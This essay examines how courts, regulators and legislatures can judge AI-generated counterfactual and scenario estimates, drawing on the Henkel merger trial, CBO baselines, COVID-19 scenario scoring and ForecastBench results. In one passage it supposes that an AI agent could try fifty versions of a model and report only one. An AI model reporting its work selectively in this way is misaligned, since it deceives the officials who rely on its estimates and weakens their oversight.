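# When institutions should defer to AI-generated counterfactual and scenario analyses

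## What counterfactual and scenario analyses are, and what it means to defer to one

A counterfactual analysis estimates what would happen, or would have happened, under an action or condition that has not occurred. A scenario projection is a model's output for one assumed set of conditions. Courts use such estimates to judge whether a merger would raise prices, regulators use them to compare possible rules, and legislatures use them to work out what a bill would cost. Economists and epidemiologists have produced them for decades with statistical and simulation models, and most of what institutions know about handling them comes from that work. AI systems now produce them too, either by answering the question directly or by building and running the models. An institution that receives one must decide how much to rely on it, and usually never learns whether it was right.

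A merger trial in New York in the summer of 2026 included a dispute over an estimate of this kind. Henkel, the German company that makes Loctite construction adhesives, wanted to buy the competing brand Liquid Nails for $725 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces merger law, asked a federal court to stop it. An FTC economist testified that the merger would harm consumers by at least $30 million a year through higher prices, lower quality, and less variety and innovation (Kowarski, 2026, *Adhesives deal would cause $30m in annual consumer harms*). An economist for the defence disputed that forecast the following week (Kowarski, 2026, *Loctite-Liquid Nails deal won't gravely harm US competition, economist testifies*). On August 14, after a seven-day trial, the court blocked the purchase (FTC, 2026), so nobody will see the prices that a merged firm would have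 charged. The opinion was still under seal on August 25, so it was not yet known how much weight the judge gave the $30 million estimate (Sheppard Mullin, 2026, *FTC's New Litigation Strategy Sticks*).

### Forecasts, conditions and scenarios

Four terms cover the statements an expert or AI system might make about such a case. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
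|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement of what will happen, usually with a probability | "There is a 60 percent chance that retail adhesive prices will rise by more than 5 percent next year." |
| Conditional forecast | A forecast of what will happen if a stated condition comes about | "If the court allows the merger, that chance is 80 percent." |
| Counterfactual analysis | An estimate of what would happen, or would have happened, under an action or condition that did not occur | "Had the court allowed the merger, prices would have been 7 percent higher." |
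| Scenario projection | A model's output for one assumed set of conditions, with no claim that those conditions are likely | "With the brands merged and no new competitor on the shelves, the model gives prices 9 percent higher after three years." |

The FTC economist's $30 million figure was at first a conditional forecast. It became a counterfactual when the court blocked the deal, because the condition could no longer be met.

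Forecasts and scenario projections both rest on assumptions. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by how the modeller handles uncertainty about those assumptions. A forecaster incorporates it into one overall probability. A scenario modeller fixes a few conditions of special interest, usually without estimating how likely they are. Assigning probabilities to a full enough set of scenarios turns them back into a forecast. For example, if a model projects a price rise of 9 percent without a new competitor and 2 percent with one, and the two cases are equally likely, the expected rise is 5.5 percent.

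The best-known scenario projection in US policymaking is probably the budget baseline of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In February 2026, CBO (2026) projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for the year and federal debt of 120 percent of GDP in 2036, if tax and spending laws generally stayed as they were. Congress will change some of those laws. The Tax Policy Center's *TPC Baseline Definitions* says that the research group's own current-law baseline "is not a forecast of future outcomes". In practice, a projection can also include what amounts to a rough probability. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) explains that when the administration has formally proposed a rule but not yet finalised it, the office typically counts half of the rule's estimated effect.

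A conditional forecast also may not estimate what an action causes. Judges presumably allow mergers more readily where competition looks healthy, so a court's approval of a merger is itself some evidence that prices will stay low. A forecast conditioned on the ruling reflects that evidence as well as any effect of the merger, but the judge needs an estimate of the effect alone. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) makes a similar distinction in macroeconomics between an ordinary conditional forecast, which projects some variables from an assumed path of others, and structural scenario analysis, in which the analyst also specifies which underlying shocks drive that path.

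### Why a counterfactual has no outcome to score

Suppose Y(1) is the price of adhesives if Loctite and Liquid Nails merge, and Y(0) is the price if they do not. The effect of the merger is Y(1) − Y(0), but we can observe only one of the two prices. The statistician Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes how researchers get around it by observing many units, for example by giving a drug to some patients and not to others and comparing the groups. This gives an average effect but does not show what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) calls the limit logical and not merely statistical. There is only one Loctite and Liquid Nails merger, so any comparison has to come from other markets or other years, and someone has to assume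 that those are similar enough.

Even after an action goes ahead, no one can observe what would have happened without it. In *Steves and Sons, Inc. v. Jeld-Wen, Inc* (2018), the Eastern District of Virginia considered a merger, closed in 2012, between suppliers of doorskins, the facings of moulded doors. The court had a record of the market after the merger, but not of the market with three competing suppliers that would otherwise have continued.

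Researchers who test AI on counterfactual questions using real data have no correct answer to compare with the AI's. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) tests forecasting models on conditions that differ from what happened. For artificial data, the researchers can generate the matching outcome because they control the process that produces the data. For real data they can't, so the test record has the empty-set symbol in place of the correct answer.

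Scenario projections are only slightly easier to check than counterfactuals. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) gives the example of an airline that projects its earnings for a 2 percent and a 5 percent increase in travel, and then sees 3 percent. The gap between projected and actual earnings combines scenario deviation, the error that arises because the assumed conditions did not occur, with model miscalibration, the error that would remain if they had. Analysts have methods for separating the two, but all of them require further assumptions.

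### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts can be compared with what happened, and two measures summarise how well a forecaster has done. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so a lower score is better.

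Suppose an economist estimates, for each of three completed mergers, the probability that prices will rise by more than 5 percent within two years.

| Merger | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 (prices rose) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 (they did not) | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 (they did not) | 0.04 |

Her Brier score is 0.41 divided by 3, or about 0.14. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. A colleague who answered one-third every time would be perfectly calibrated on these cases, since the rise happened in one of the three. But he would score 0.22, worse than she did, because he never distinguishes A from B and C. Three cases are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. Forecasting tournaments use hundreds of questions, and the people who prove unusually accurate in them are called superforecasters.

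Suppose a court blocked another merger, D, after the economist had put the chance of a price rise at 0.8 if the deal went through. The deal never happened, so there is no outcome to record as 1 or 0, and the row drops out of her score. If courts tend to block the mergers that look most harmful, the missing rows are the ones where the forecast mattered most, and a good score on the rest may not carry over to them. Even for merger A, the score measures only how well she predicted prices, not whether the merger caused the rise, which is a counterfactual question.

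### How people and machines produce an estimate

In regression, the oldest common method, an analyst fits an equation to past cases and then changes one input. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024) describes using it to estimate what an online loan would have earned at a different interest rate. Researchers select loans that the platform had priced efficiently, fit an equation relating return to interest rate while holding loan and borrower features fixed, and then put in the new rate. A reviewer can inspect the data, the choice of variables, the coefficients and their margins of error, and refit the equation with other variables, but these checks will not reveal a factor that nobody measured.

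A structural model derives outcomes from assumed behaviour, such as firms setting the most profitable prices. In a merger case, according to teaching materials from Applied Antitrust, the core reasoning is that a brand that raises its price loses some buyers to its closest rival. If one firm owns both brands, it keeps those sales, so a price rise that used to lose money may become profitable. Every assumption appears as an equation or a number, such as the share of departing buyers who switch to the firm's other brand, so an opposing expert can change one and recompute the result.

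Epidemiologists more often use mechanistic simulation, which moves a system forward step by step under fixed rules. A standard epidemic model sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and shifts them between the groups at set rates. The size of the outbreak depends on factors such as how quickly the pathogen spreads and how many people are vaccinated. Reviewers can read the rules, rerun the code with other values, and check archived projections against what happened. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began gathering projections from many teams in December 2020 and built up nearly 1.8 million. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* found that the Hub's scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before unexpected variants invalidated their assumptions.

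Asking a language model directly is much quicker but leaves much less to inspect. Yang gave GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, the details of 10,000 loans and asked it to predict which ones the lender would have to write off. Given the same facts, it predicted write-offs for 1.7 percent of the loans when told to act as the borrower and 36.1 percent when told to act as an expert in credit risk. The true share was 12.3 percent. Adding the platform's average figures to the expert prompt lowered the prediction to 27.6 percent, and adding the predictions of a conventional machine-learning model lowered it to 20.0 percent. Newer models may be far steadier, but an institution can still inspect only the prompt, the model version, the reply, and how much the reply changes when the prompt is reworded. There is no short equation to check, and any reasoning the model writes out is further output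 from the same system, which may leave out what determined the number.

In an agent simulation, many artificial actors interact, and language models now often play them. For the adhesives case, an analyst might create several thousand simulated shoppers and a few store buyers, run the market once with separate owners and once with a single owner, and compare prices. Reviewers can read the instructions to each actor and the full log of its choices. It is harder to trace the overall result back to an assumption, because a language-model shopper's sensitivity to price comes from its training and isn't written down as a number that an opponent could dispute.

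Finally, an AI agent can do the analyst's job by finding data, choosing one of the methods above, writing and running the code, and reporting the results. The product is an ordinary regression or simulation, which reviewers can inspect like any other. Reviewers also need a complete log of the work, because an agent can try fifty versions of a model in an afternoon and report one, and only the log would reveal the rest. Human economists can do the same, but more slowly. An institution that wants the log should ask for it before the work begins.

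### What it means to defer

Deferring to an estimate means giving it more weight than one's own reading of the evidence would give it, up to adopting it outright. Deference can be described on a scale with four positions.

At the lowest level of deference, the institution ignores the estimate. A judge can do this formally by ruling evidence inadmissible. Admissibility is whether a court may consider evidence at all, while weight is how much admitted evidence affects the decision.

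One position up, the estimate is one piece of evidence among others and can be outweighed. JD Supra's *GTCR/Surmodics Win on Divestiture, Share Analysis and Captive Capacity* describes a merger case in which the court found the companies' recent bidding data more persuasive than the government's analysis, which had left out the customers' ability to make the product themselves. A judge who weighs an estimate this way, purely on her own reading of it, is not yet deferring to it.

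At a higher level of deference, the estimate is a default that stands unless someone gives good reasons to depart from it. US merger law has a default of this type, though it rests on market shares and not on a simulation. A merger that leaves a market highly concentrated is presumed unlawful unless the companies rebut the presumption. An official's departure from a model's recommendation is called an override. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

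At the highest level of deference, the institution adopts the estimate outright. A 2010 US budget law comes close. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the White House budget office must order automatic spending cuts if its running tally of estimated costs shows a net increase in the deficit. No official weighs the estimate again at that point, though Congress can still prevent the cuts and often has. Philosophers debate the same choice in general terms. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts letting an AI's output replace one's own reasons with adding it to them.

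An institution can also defer to an analysis's calculations without deferring to its choice of question. In its complaint against Henkel, the FTC (2025) treated retail stores as a separate market, where brands compete for shelf space and customers buy adhesive by the unit. This excluded distributors, which the FTC itself says carry more brands. The companies disputed this definition throughout their opening statements, as Kowarski (2026) reported in *Loctite, Liquid Nails owners dispute FTC market definition at US trial*. Including distributors would give the merging brands more rivals and probably reduce the estimated harm. A judge could therefore accept all of the economist's arithmetic and still reject the $30 million estimate.

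The distinction is unusually easy to measure in the budget baseline because statute sets most of the rules CBO works under. In the January 2025 baseline, assumptions required by law added $3.1 trillion, before interest, to the deficit projected for 2026 to 2035. Assuming that expiring programmes continue added $1.8 trillion, most of it for food assistance. Assuming that benefits continue in full after a trust fund runs out, as CBO expects the main Social Security fund to do in 2033, added $1.7 trillion. Assuming that expiring excise taxes continue reduced the total by $0.4 trillion. A legislator can trust CBO's calculations completely and still want the figure without those assumptions, which CBO typically supplies when a bill affects such a programme.

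For the COVID-19 hub, epidemic modellers chose the scenarios together with coordinators and public health agencies. Runge and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on the audience. For example, the federal health agency decides whether to recommend a vaccination, while a hospital has to treat that recommendation as an uncertainty. An AI agent asked an open question, such as whether a merger would hurt consumers, makes such modelling choices alone unless someone specifies them. It picks the market, the years of data and which rivals to include. An official who adopts its estimate also adopts those choices, perhaps without having seen them.

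How much of this anyone examines depends a good deal on the institution. A civil court requires one side to prove its case, usually by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not). The standard also depends on the order a party wants. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the FTC can generally win a preliminary injunction by raising sufficiently serious questions about a merger, but the permanent injunction it sought against Henkel requires it to meet the same standard as the Justice Department. An estimate that is good enough for the first order might be too weak for the second. The time a court takes also varies. The Henkel case took eight months from complaint to ruling, with an economist on each side. According to A&O Shearman's *Federal Court Grants Temporary Restraining Order*, another court relied on economist testimony in March 2026 to rule on an emergency request to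 stop two broadcasters from integrating. An appeals court can review the result in both settings.

A US regulator writing a rule doesn't bear a burden of proof as a party at trial does. It usually has months or years, but it must explain its reasoning on a public record, and a court can strike the rule down if that reasoning is arbitrary. Legislators and ministers mostly face neither a burden of proof nor a court that checks their forecasts, and their deadlines depend on events. Designing one round of scenarios for the COVID-19 hub took a median of 32.5 days and once took 86. In January 2026 CBO told a congressman who had asked about a Medicare drug-pricing bill that it expected to have a range of estimates by late spring. Officials whose deadlines depend on events are the most tempted to use a fast AI-generated estimate, and they have no opposing expert whose job is to challenge it.

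## How a what-if estimate can be checked

Officials who receive a fast AI-generated estimate can ask what checks it has passed, even when no opposing expert is there to challenge it. The outcome it describes never happens, so researchers test something close to it. They score a model's projections when real conditions turn out close to the ones it assumed, try its method on a problem that a randomised experiment has already answered, or test the analyst in a simulation that can be run with and without the change being studied. The value of a good result depends on how closely the test resembles the question the institution has to decide.

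### Two sources of error

Suppose a health agency asks how many people a winter epidemic will put in hospital if 50 percent of older adults take a vaccine. A model projects 1,200. In the event 60 percent take it, and hospitals admit 900. The projection was 300 too high, but nobody had asked the model about 60 percent. Howerton and Lessler split the gap into model miscalibration and scenario deviation:

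projection − observation = (projection − true outcome at 50 percent) + (true outcome at 50 percent − observation)

The first bracket is the miscalibration, and the second is the scenario deviation. Suppose the true outcome at 50 percent would have been 1,050, and a rival model had projected 850. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Projection | Observed | Total miss | Model miscalibration | Scenario deviation |
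|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,200 | 900 | +300 | +150 | +150 |
| Model B | 850 | 900 | −50 | −200 | +150 |

Model B is the worse model, even though its miss is a sixth the size of Model A's. It was 200 too low for the scenario it described, but higher vaccination offset most of that error. Howerton and Lessler therefore also add the absolute values of the two errors, which gives 300 for Model A and 350 for Model B. They argue that miscalibration is the error that matters, since officials plan around the scenarios as modelled. An agency that used Model B to plan hospital beds would have been 200 short if vaccination had stopped at 50 percent.

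Rerunning each model at the 60 percent that occurred only partly helps, because a model can be right at that rate and still misjudge the effect of changing it. Suppose Model A, rerun at 60 percent, gives exactly 900. This matches the actual outcome, but the model is still 150 too high at 50 percent. It therefore implies that the extra ten points of vaccination kept 300 people out of hospital, when the true number was 150. An agency deciding whether to pay for a vaccination campaign needs that difference, and Model A would double it. A model that was 150 too high at both rates would look worse in the rerun but get the difference right.

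### Estimating the number nobody observed

In practice no one has the 1,050. Howerton and Lessler compare three ways of getting round this.

The easiest method is to score only the scenarios that turned out close to reality and assume that the remaining deviation did no harm. Someone has to decide how close is close enough. If the agency accepts 50 percent as near enough to 60, it attributes an error of 300 to Model A, whose own error was 150, and an error of 50 to Model B, whose own error was 200. If the agency insists on a closer match, it may have no scenarios left to score. Even a fair score on the nearest scenario is weak evidence about the others, which may include the worst cases that officials most wanted to understand.

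Another method uses differences between places. If 50 states end the winter with different vaccination rates, the modellers can rerun their model for each state at its actual rate and subtract the observed outcome from the result. They then fit a curve relating these errors to the vaccination rate and use it to estimate the typical error at 50 percent. The method assumes that a state's vaccination rate is unrelated to the model's error for that state. This could easily be false if, for example, states with low vaccination also count their hospital patients less carefully. The modellers must also rerun the original model without using anything they have learned since, though they have a strong incentive to improve it. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a simple stand-in beforehand that reproduces the model's output at any vaccination rate.

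The last method also uses the 50 states, but fits a curve to their hospital admissions instead of the model's errors. That curve, adjusted for other differences between the states, estimates what each would have seen at 50 percent, and the agency compares the projection with this estimate. No one has to rerun anything, and the analyst can use established techniques of causal inference. But this estimate is itself a counterfactual, so any bias in it also biases the model's score. A simple curve may miss herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an outbreak dies out, while the epidemic model under test may well include it. The method also works better for a season's total than for weekly counts.

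To see which method works best, Howerton and Lessler simulated a case where they knew the missing number. They created 50 locations, each with its own epidemic and a vaccination rate between 30 and 50 percent. They then projected the size of each epidemic at 30 and at 50 percent vaccination, using models that had the wrong speed of spread for the pathogen. Because the epidemics were simulated, they could also run each one at both vaccination rates and calculate every model's actual error.

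Scoring the closest scenario gave biased answers at both rates, and the bias was larger where actual vaccination was further from the assumed rate. The other two methods, fitting the errors and fitting the outcomes, estimated the average error about equally well. Fitting the errors reproduced the full spread of errors in 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario, compared with 10 of 20 for fitting the outcomes. Fitting the outcomes also worked properly only when the researchers supplied each location's true rate of disease spread, which nobody would know in a real epidemic.

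The test was easy because every model had roughly the right structure, the data contained no measurement error, and the reruns were exact and honest. Howerton and Lessler still recommend fitting the outcomes in most cases, because this needs no reruns and compares every model with the same estimate of what would have happened. They prefer fitting the errors where something like herd immunity matters, and think doing both is probably safest. Each method failed often even in this easy test, so it seems an agency should at least ask for both.

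Both of the better methods need many places that actually differ in the condition of interest. A court reviewing a single merger usually doesn't have such a set of places to compare. Agencies that regularly commission scenarios are in a better position to check them, provided they plan for it. Howerton and Lessler advise these agencies to define each scenario by a quantity that someone will later measure, and to write the evaluation plan alongside the scenarios so that nobody can later choose a method that makes the results look good.

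### How the COVID-19 hub's projections scored

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub used the easiest method, scoring the scenarios closest to reality. Howerton and Lessler both worked on that evaluation, but now advise against the method in most cases. The evaluation covers 14 rounds of projections released between February 2021 and November 2022. Nearly all rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

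*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* first checked whether reality had fallen between the two levels set for each uncertainty. It had for 14 of the 19 uncertainties with data to judge. The evaluation then excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant, which were a fifth of all projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, it kept only the scenario, or sometimes two, that best matched events, which left 31 percent of the original combinations of scenario and week.

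On those, the hub's combined projection did much better than its individual models. Each projection came with a range that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time. The combined ranges contained it 79 percent of the time for cases, 80 percent for hospitalisations and 78 percent for deaths, while a typical single model's ranges contained it around 40 percent of the time. The evaluation's abstract calls the combined result near target. That seems generous, since outcomes fell outside the range about four times as often as they should have. But an agency relying on one team's model would have been far more misled about how much could go wrong.

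The evaluation also used a score that rewards narrow ranges as long as they contain the outcome. By this measure, the combined projection beat an assumption that current levels would continue, by 39 percent for hospitalisations and 58 percent for deaths. It did worse than a sister project's four-week-ahead forecasts, by 41 percent for hospitalisations and 104 percent for deaths. Those forecasters had newer data for most of the period, which makes this a hard comparison for projections that run for months. The projections identified the direction of the trend in 43 percent of cases, against 33 percent for random guessing, but they were weakest at predicting increases, identifying only 24 percent of them.

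If the models were well calibrated, projections for the scenarios nearest to reality should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. The team concluded that in the other 18, the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons, as with Model B above. The evaluators may also have picked the wrong scenario as nearest in some rounds, because they had no usable data on distancing rules.

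The opposite happened in the Delta wave of 2021. Two rounds of scenarios assumed ranges that included the variant's actual transmissibility, but their projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. The evaluation attributes this to factors including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and changes in behaviour after a quiet early summer. The second round assumed too little vaccination in all its scenarios. The first round's range included the actual vaccine uptake, so an official who checked only that round's headline assumptions would have found nothing wrong.

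The evaluation did not try to score the differences between scenarios, though arguably the most important use of the projections relied on them. Two of the later rounds informed the 2022 US decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages, and that decision depended on the difference between projections with and without the boosters.

### Checking a method against an experiment

Randomised experiments measure the average difference an action makes across many people. Without looking at an experiment's result, an analyst can estimate the same difference by applying a standard statistical method to non-experimental data, then compare the estimate with the result.

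In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), the economist Robert LaLonde checked what-if estimates against the result of an experiment. In the mid-1970s, a US programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration offered temporary jobs to people with serious difficulty finding work, including former prisoners and people who had left school early. It chose them by lottery from eligible applicants. For men, the experiment showed that the programme raised later earnings by about $900 a year. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do.

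In one of those surveys, the men earned over $15,000 a year more than the trainees, mainly because most of them had never had as much trouble finding work. LaLonde tried many of the standard methods economists then used to adjust for such differences. The estimates varied widely, and many showed the programme reducing earnings. Some passed the usual statistical tests of a model's soundness but were still far from the experimental result. Without the experiment, an economist would have had no reliable way to pick the right estimate.

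Later researchers reached a more qualified view. *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* (Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba, 1999) compared trainees only with survey members who closely resembled them. Its estimates came within a few hundred dollars of the experimental figure, about $1,800 for the subset of men studied. *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd, 2005) showed that this success depended heavily on which men and which background variables the analysis included.

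Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu (2024) reanalysed LaLonde's data in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* and found that modern methods mostly agree once the analyst compares only similar people. But they warn that the shared estimate may still not be the causal effect, because all the methods can fail to adjust for the same unmeasured difference. They recommend placebo tests, in which the analyst applies the method to something the programme cannot have affected, such as earnings before it began. If the analyst finds an "effect" there, the groups were different from the start.

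The warning also applies when an AI agent reports that fifty versions of an analysis all gave similar answers. An official might reasonably find that reassuring, but LaLonde's data are a reason to ask for a placebo test as well. An institution could also repeat his exercise with the agent, using an experiment whose results are not yet public. His own data would be a poor choice because they appear in so many textbooks and papers that a language model may have memorized the answer.

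### When a new policy changes the relationship

A method can pass all these tests and still fail when an institution uses it to evaluate a new policy. Robert Lucas, another economist, explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). People act on what they expect, and their expectations depend partly on the policy in force. A relationship estimated under one policy may therefore change when the policy does.

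Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. For years people expect 2 percent. When inflation reaches 4 percent, unemployment falls to 4 percent, and when inflation drops to zero, unemployment rises to 6 percent. An analyst who fits a line to these data finds that

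unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The line fits the old data perfectly, and it implies that permanent inflation of 6 percent would bring unemployment down to 3 percent. When a government tries this, workers and firms soon come to expect 6 percent, so inflation no longer surprises them and unemployment returns to 5 percent. The line would have passed a test on the old data even if the analyst had set aside half of it for that purpose.

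The same difficulty affects the comparison across states. If people in states with high voluntary vaccination are also more careful in other ways, or if a mandate leads people to drop other precautions, the curve from voluntary vaccination will be wrong for a mandate. Experiments can have this problem too, since a trial with a few thousand trainees cannot show what happens when a government trains everyone and the graduates compete for the same jobs.

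Lucas's critique is one reason economists build structural models, which are meant to start from features that a policy doesn't change, such as consumers' preferences and production costs. Writing the equations in terms of preferences doesn't guarantee that a model has found such features, so this has to be tested against data. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003) that small policy changes within the range people are used to may leave expectations nearly unchanged, so ordinary statistical projections can still be useful for them despite the critique. The most direct check is whether the statistical relationship behind a projection held through an earlier policy change of similar size.

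Language models seem exposed to the same problem, because what they have learned about how people respond comes from text about past policies. An agent that fits a regression to answer a particular question has the problem too, as regressions usually do.

### Running history twice

Simulations are one setting where researchers can observe both the factual and the counterfactual outcome, because they can run a simulated world to the end, go back, change one decision and run it again. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, built its Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS) programme around this idea. Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it, and agencies turn such conclusions into standard practice. IARPA noted in its *Proposers Day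 Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) that hardly anyone had measured how often such conclusions are right.

According to IARPA, the FOCUS programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. One was the strategy game *Civilization V*, in which players might have to judge whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who took part in the programme, explained in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that the game lets researchers check counterfactual answers, which they cannot do with real history. Like real history, the game is complex, early events shape later ones, and chance plays a role.

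*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes one IARPA-funded competition. It was almost certainly part of FOCUS, since its contract number is two away from the one in *The “What If” Continuum*, an announcement by the FOCUS contractor Charles River Analytics. Participants trained for an hour on one of five simulations and for three hours on a structured way of reasoning. They then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days, answering 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. Each person studied what had happened in the original game, built a causal model with at least five factors, and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. Team members then discussed their disagreements and revised their forecasts.

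The researchers tested ways to combine the three members' answers. Including each person's first forecast along with the revised one worked best, lowering the error score by 0.0066 compared with a plain average. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about what happened in the original game raised the error by 0.0019. These differences are tiny, and the poster reports no margins of error, so the second could easily be chance. It is still weak evidence against choosing a counterfactual analyst by their record on ordinary facts.

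IARPA's summary credits FOCUS with improving how analysts learn from the past, but gives no figures for how much more accurate they became. Skill in one simulated world also seems not to carry over easily to the next. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes five versions of a reasoning process, built for five sets of challenges. The paper presents this as evidence of flexibility, and it may be, but a real decision comes without a practice set to tune the process on. Tetlock called the step from simulated worlds to the real one a "leap of faith" and said the ultimate validation would be better counterfactual reasoning outside the game. Researchers now score AI systems in a similar way, for example with the strategy game Freeciv in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), and applying those scores to real decisions requires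 the same leap.

### What a passed check entitles an institution to believe

| Check passed | What the institution may believe | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Good scores on the scenarios closest to reality | The model is usable for conditions near those that occurred | Its accuracy in distant scenarios, and on differences between scenarios |
| Small estimated errors across many places | The model's typical error is small within the range of conditions those places covered | Its error in any one place, or outside that range |
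| Agreement with a randomised experiment | The method can recover an average effect from data of that kind | Other populations, poorer data, and a programme on a much larger scale |
| A relationship that held through an earlier policy change | People's responses survived a change of that size and type | Larger changes, or ones nobody has tried |
| Accurate answers in a simulated world | The analyst or AI system can work out causes under that world's rules | Whether the skill transfers to real markets, epidemics or governments |

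Every row of the table concerns the model, the method or the analyst, and none establishes that a particular estimate is correct. An institution can usually get, at most, a record of how far similar estimates have missed, and it should use that record to set the range around the new one. For example, the hub's 95 percent ranges had contained the outcome only about 80 percent of the time. A health agency that knew this could have planned for a wider range than the next report gave.

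A judge could not order an experiment or a rerun to check the $30 million estimate in the adhesives case. The closest thing to a track record would be studies of completed mergers that compare predicted prices with actual ones. An AI agent that writes a new model for each question has no track record for that model, but it can have one for its procedure if someone has tried the same procedure on enough questions with known answers and kept all the results, including the bad ones.

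## How accurate AI forecasts are

The largest public record of AI accuracy comes from ordinary forecasts. An official considering an AI-generated estimate will probably hear about this record first, usually as a claim that AI systems now forecast as well as the best humans. That claim is about right for short-range questions with clear answers, but it became so only during 2026, and people still dispute how much of the accuracy comes from prediction markets.

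### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions about future events, so no system can have seen the answers in training. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. One from September 2025 was whether the US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before the end of the year.

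Entrants to the main leaderboard may use any tools. For market questions, they can also see the crowd's probability, usually from about ten days before forecasts are due. A separate leaderboard covers language models without tools or crowd forecasts. The overall score gives equal weight to the two types of question.

Raw Brier scores are misleading when forecasters answer different questions, because some questions are much harder than others. For a market question, the institute therefore subtracts the market's own squared error on the day forecasts were due. Two invented questions show the effect:

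| | Market price | Forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's squared gap | Market's squared gap | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Question 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.11 |

A score of zero means the forecaster matched the market, and lower scores are better. The forecaster was further from the truth on Question 2, but it scored below zero there because the market was even further off.

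Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. This method depends on forecasters answering some of the same questions. Older AI models share questions with the superforecasters, and newer models share questions with older ones. The newest systems share none with the superforecasters, so the institute compares the two indirectly, through the intermediate AI models.

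The human scores come from a single round of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made on July 21, 2024. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores from the institute's published data and found that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The forecasts on those 57 questions make up half of the superforecasters' overall score.

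### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, trailed with 0.101. The adjustment adds back an average difficulty so that the scores resemble ordinary Brier scores. By January 2026, after the institute opened the benchmark to outside teams, the gap had narrowed to 0.017, with a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from Cassi AI tied for second place behind the superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, extends the trend in a straight line and projects parity in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

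AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that, if the two sides were equally accurate, the choice of questions would by chance produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 percent of the time. That is no reason to think they differ, but it doesn't show that they are equal. Similarly, getting six heads in ten coin flips gives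 a one-sided p-value of 0.38 against the coin being fair, but it is also what one would expect from a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time.

To show equality, an analyst would have to choose in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole plausible range for the true gap falls within that limit. The institute did not claim to have done this. It said that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. "Likely parity" seems fair for Cassi but slightly overstates the evidence for the rest.

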